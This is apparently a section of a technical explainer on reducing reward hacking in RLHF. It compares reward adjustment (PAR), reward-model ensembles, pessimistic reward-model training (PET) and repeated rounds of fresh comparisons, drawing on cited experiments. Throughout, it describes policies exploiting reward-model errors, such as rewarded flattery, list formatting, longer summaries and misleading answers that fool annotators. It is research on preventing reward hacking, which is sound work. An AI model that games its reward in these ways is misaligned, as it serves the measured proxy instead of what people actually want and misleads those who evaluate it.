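PAR kept the policy near its best level until the end of the pass but didn't raise that level. Its main benefit is giving developers more time to stop training. Clipping to a running average probably failed because the limits rise with the policy's scores. According to the January 2026 abstract, PAR beat its competitors by at least 5 percentage points, but its lead over min–max rescaling was 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length correction.

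In a second pass over the data, the win rate held up under PAR but not under min–max rescaling. Fu and colleagues still expect reward hacking if training continues long enough. They used ten reference responses per prompt by default, but one worked about as well. Applying $\sigma$ to the raw score with no reference responses worked much worse. The level of raw scores is arbitrary, so without a reference, training may start on a flat part of $\sigma$.

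PAR reduces the effect of an error most when the response already scores far above the reference. Suppose an error raises a response's lead over the reference from 4 points to 14. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the error would multiply the response's odds under the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective by $e^{200}$ if the raw score were used, but by only 1.4 with PAR. But an error that raises a response's lead from 0 to 2 points still multiplies its odds by about 2,000 with PAR. The policy can therefore still learn to exploit modest errors, such as extra reward for compliments.

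PAR has no effect on RAFT with local ranking because it preserves the order of the scores. It can affect RAFT only if developers subtract a KL penalty before ranking or rank responses to different prompts together. Evidence for PAR outside PPO is also limited. When Fu and colleagues used GRPO, they saw no reward hacking even with ordinary scores, and PAR was only slightly better late in training.

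### Combining several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them may not fool the rest. An ensemble scores each response with all of them and combines the results. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the researchers compared three rules:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimization
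- the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization

Suppose four of five reward models score a bad response at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6. All five score a better response at 1.5.

| Rule | Overrated response | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The mean still favours the overrated response, while the two cautious rules favour the better one.

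The researchers trained five proxy reward models on the same gold-labelled comparisons, using a different random seed for each. Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, they saw no overoptimization with either cautious rule for combining the five scores. Averaging the scores did lead to overoptimization when they flipped 25% of the labels. With those noisy labels, all three rules reached a final gold reward up to about 75% higher than a single reward model did.

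Overoptimization was harder to control in PPO. The cautious rules reduced it on their own, but preventing it also required a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with no noticeable loss in performance. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. Four or five reward models worked about equally well, and better than three.

These results come from a favourable setting, because the gold model's labels were either exact or wrong at random, which left the proxies few systematic human biases to learn. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human comparisons for two of its three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

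They pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and model size let them compare two kinds of ensemble. The members of a *fine-tuning ensemble* share one pretrained model, while those of a *pretraining ensemble* each start from a different one.

The reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, yet often disagreed about new responses. When two reward models were built from different pretrained models, they ranked different responses best out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models built from the same pretrained model agreed more often, so comparing them revealed fewer of their errors.

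Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of 3-billion-parameter reward models on Reddit summaries, using best-of-n sampling. A pretraining ensemble that used the mean beat the SFT model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and an average of 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2, which hadn't been trained on those comparisons, the ensembles still did better than single models, but the researchers detected more reward hacking under PPO.

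Ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. In helpfulness training, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human comparisons to roughly 50%, both with the pretraining ensemble and with three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with less information has fewer chances to be wrong.

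The earlier split of a score into quality, shared error and separate error, $r_i = g + s + e_i$, explains why. Across $n$ reward models, the mean and variance of the scores are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i = g + s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i, \qquad \text{Var}_i(r_i) = \text{Var}_i(e_i).$$

Averaging the reward models in an ensemble shrinks their separate errors but not their shared error $s$. The shared error doesn't affect the variance between members either, so a penalty on disagreement can't detect it. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy into that region, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

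Developers must also put the reward models' scores on a common baseline before combining them. Otherwise, a model may give the lowest score only because its arbitrary baseline is the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

An ensemble of five also needs five models in memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead attached three output layers to one shared network and found that this reduced overoptimization under PPO. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites other research finding that giving each member its own low-rank adapter works better than giving it only its own output layer. Another approach is to average the weights of several reward models into one. When Fu and colleagues did this with five models, the policy's win rate was 60.7% after one pass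 but fell during a second. These lower-memory methods all rely on a shared pretrained model, so they're unlikely to remove the errors that survived in the fine-tuning ensembles.

### Training a pessimistic reward model

A reward model can also learn to distrust its own favourites. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, propose a method called PET, which fine-tunes an existing reward model before any policy training. Each step works as follows:

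1. Sample $n$ responses to each prompt from the SFT model.
2. Pick the response that the current reward model scores highest.
3. Subtract the score of a response from the reference policy.
4. Adjust the reward model to reduce this difference while still predicting the human comparisons well.

In symbols, PET looks for the reward model $r$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{best}}) - r(x, y_{\text{ref}})\big] + w\,\mathcal{L}(r),$$

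where $y_{\text{best}}$ is the winner under $r$ itself, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on the comparisons, and $w$ sets how much the comparisons count. If a winner scores highly for reasons that the comparisons support, lowering its score increases the loss. If the high score is a guess about an unfamiliar kind of response, PET can lower it at little cost. The method needs no new labels.

Xu and colleagues tested PET with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. The table shows how often a Qwen model preferred the selected response to a human-written one, for different numbers of samples.

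| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| After PET | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

These results almost certainly come from TL;DR, the Reddit summarization dataset, although the original table's caption labels them as IMDB, a set of film reviews. The text around the table describes the summarization task, and a later table repeats one of the figures under summarization. The IMDB experiment used a different measure, the likelihood that a review is positive, and its values were around 90% or higher.

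PET helped at every $n$, but its lead shrank from 9.8 percentage points at 16 samples to 2.6 at 128. The ordinary reward model's results never declined as $n$ grew, so there was no visible overoptimization for PET to prevent. The PPO results are a better test of that:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from the reference policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
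| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| After PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| After PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PPO ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward model but not the one trained after PET. The post-PET policy reached a KL divergence of 114 nats from its starting point and still did as well as the best penalized policy, so a large KL divergence does not prove reward hacking. Xu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can exclude good policies, since adding one after PET lowered the win rate.

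KL may still be a useful warning sign. The policy with the lowest win rate also had the highest KL, and the experiment didn't compare the two unpenalized policies at the same KL. Training against the ordinary reward model might also have produced a decent policy before KL reached 193 nats.

PET's advantage over a well-chosen penalty was also small on summaries, at 40.8% against 40.2%. It was larger on IMDB, at 98.3% against 91.8% for PPO with a penalty. The language model that labelled the IMDB comparisons also scored the results, so those scores were the true reward.

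Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for PET, but only for policies that pick the best of $n$ responses. The guarantee assumes that the reward model could in principle represent the true reward, and it compares PET only with policies that the dataset covers well. With the 64 samples used during PET, the winners are at most 3.2 nats from the SFT model, so the proof doesn't explain the good experimental result at 114 nats. PET also can't correct a bias that the comparisons support. If annotators preferred long answers, lowering the scores of long winners would increase the loss.

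### Retraining on fresh comparisons

Developers can collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses as evidence about the behaviour the reward model has been overrating. They then train a new reward model and optimize the policy again, and can repeat this for several rounds. Meta did this for Llama 2, collecting comparisons weekly, but had no control run to show how much it helped.

Wolf and colleagues ran a controlled simulation with four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer. They then trained a new proxy, usually with 70 million parameters, and ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They used eight random seeds for most variants.

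The gap between proxy and gold rewards shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward became negative at distances beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at those distances when each round started from the SFT model. Most of the improvement came early, and for most variants the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Every variant still showed some overoptimization after four rounds.

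The best variant trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the SFT model. It did well partly because it had more data, since the fourth reward model had four times as many comparisons as the first. But reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did much better than in the first round, so using recent comparisons also helps.

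An ensemble of the reward models from all rounds was no better than the latest model alone when each had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, ensembles improved considerably and came close to the variant that pooled all the data.

Gao and colleagues had predicted the benefit of repeated rounds from their PPO law, $R(d) = d(a - b\log d)$. Suppose developers split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same law, the total gain is

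$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

The rounds therefore add $b\,d\log k$ to the gold reward. With the earlier illustrative values of $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, and $d$ fixed at the single-round peak of 4.5, the prediction is:

| Rounds | Added by repetition | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.88 |
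| 4 | 1.24 | 2.14 |

Each extra round adds less than the one before, which matches the general pattern Wolf and colleagues found. But a logarithm never levels off, and Gao and colleagues caution that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. They also expect extra rounds to leave the loss from random error unchanged, because that loss is part of $a$.

The simulation doesn't directly test the formula. Gao and colleagues assume that the policy continues from round to round, that the distances add up, and that $a$ and $b$ stay constant. In the best variant, the policy returned to the SFT model each round, and the reward models improved as the data grew. The variant that continued from the previous policy performed worst. This seems to contradict the prediction, but its rounds were long enough for the policy to overoptimize, while the formula divides one distance into shorter steps.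 Nobody has tested short rounds that stop before the gold reward falls, and the simulation didn't include RAFT.

New comparisons correct only the errors that annotators notice. The simulation's gold model was right by definition, but misleading answers can fool people, as Wen and colleagues found in their experiments. If the same people label the next round under the same time limit, the new reward model will learn to reward those answers too.
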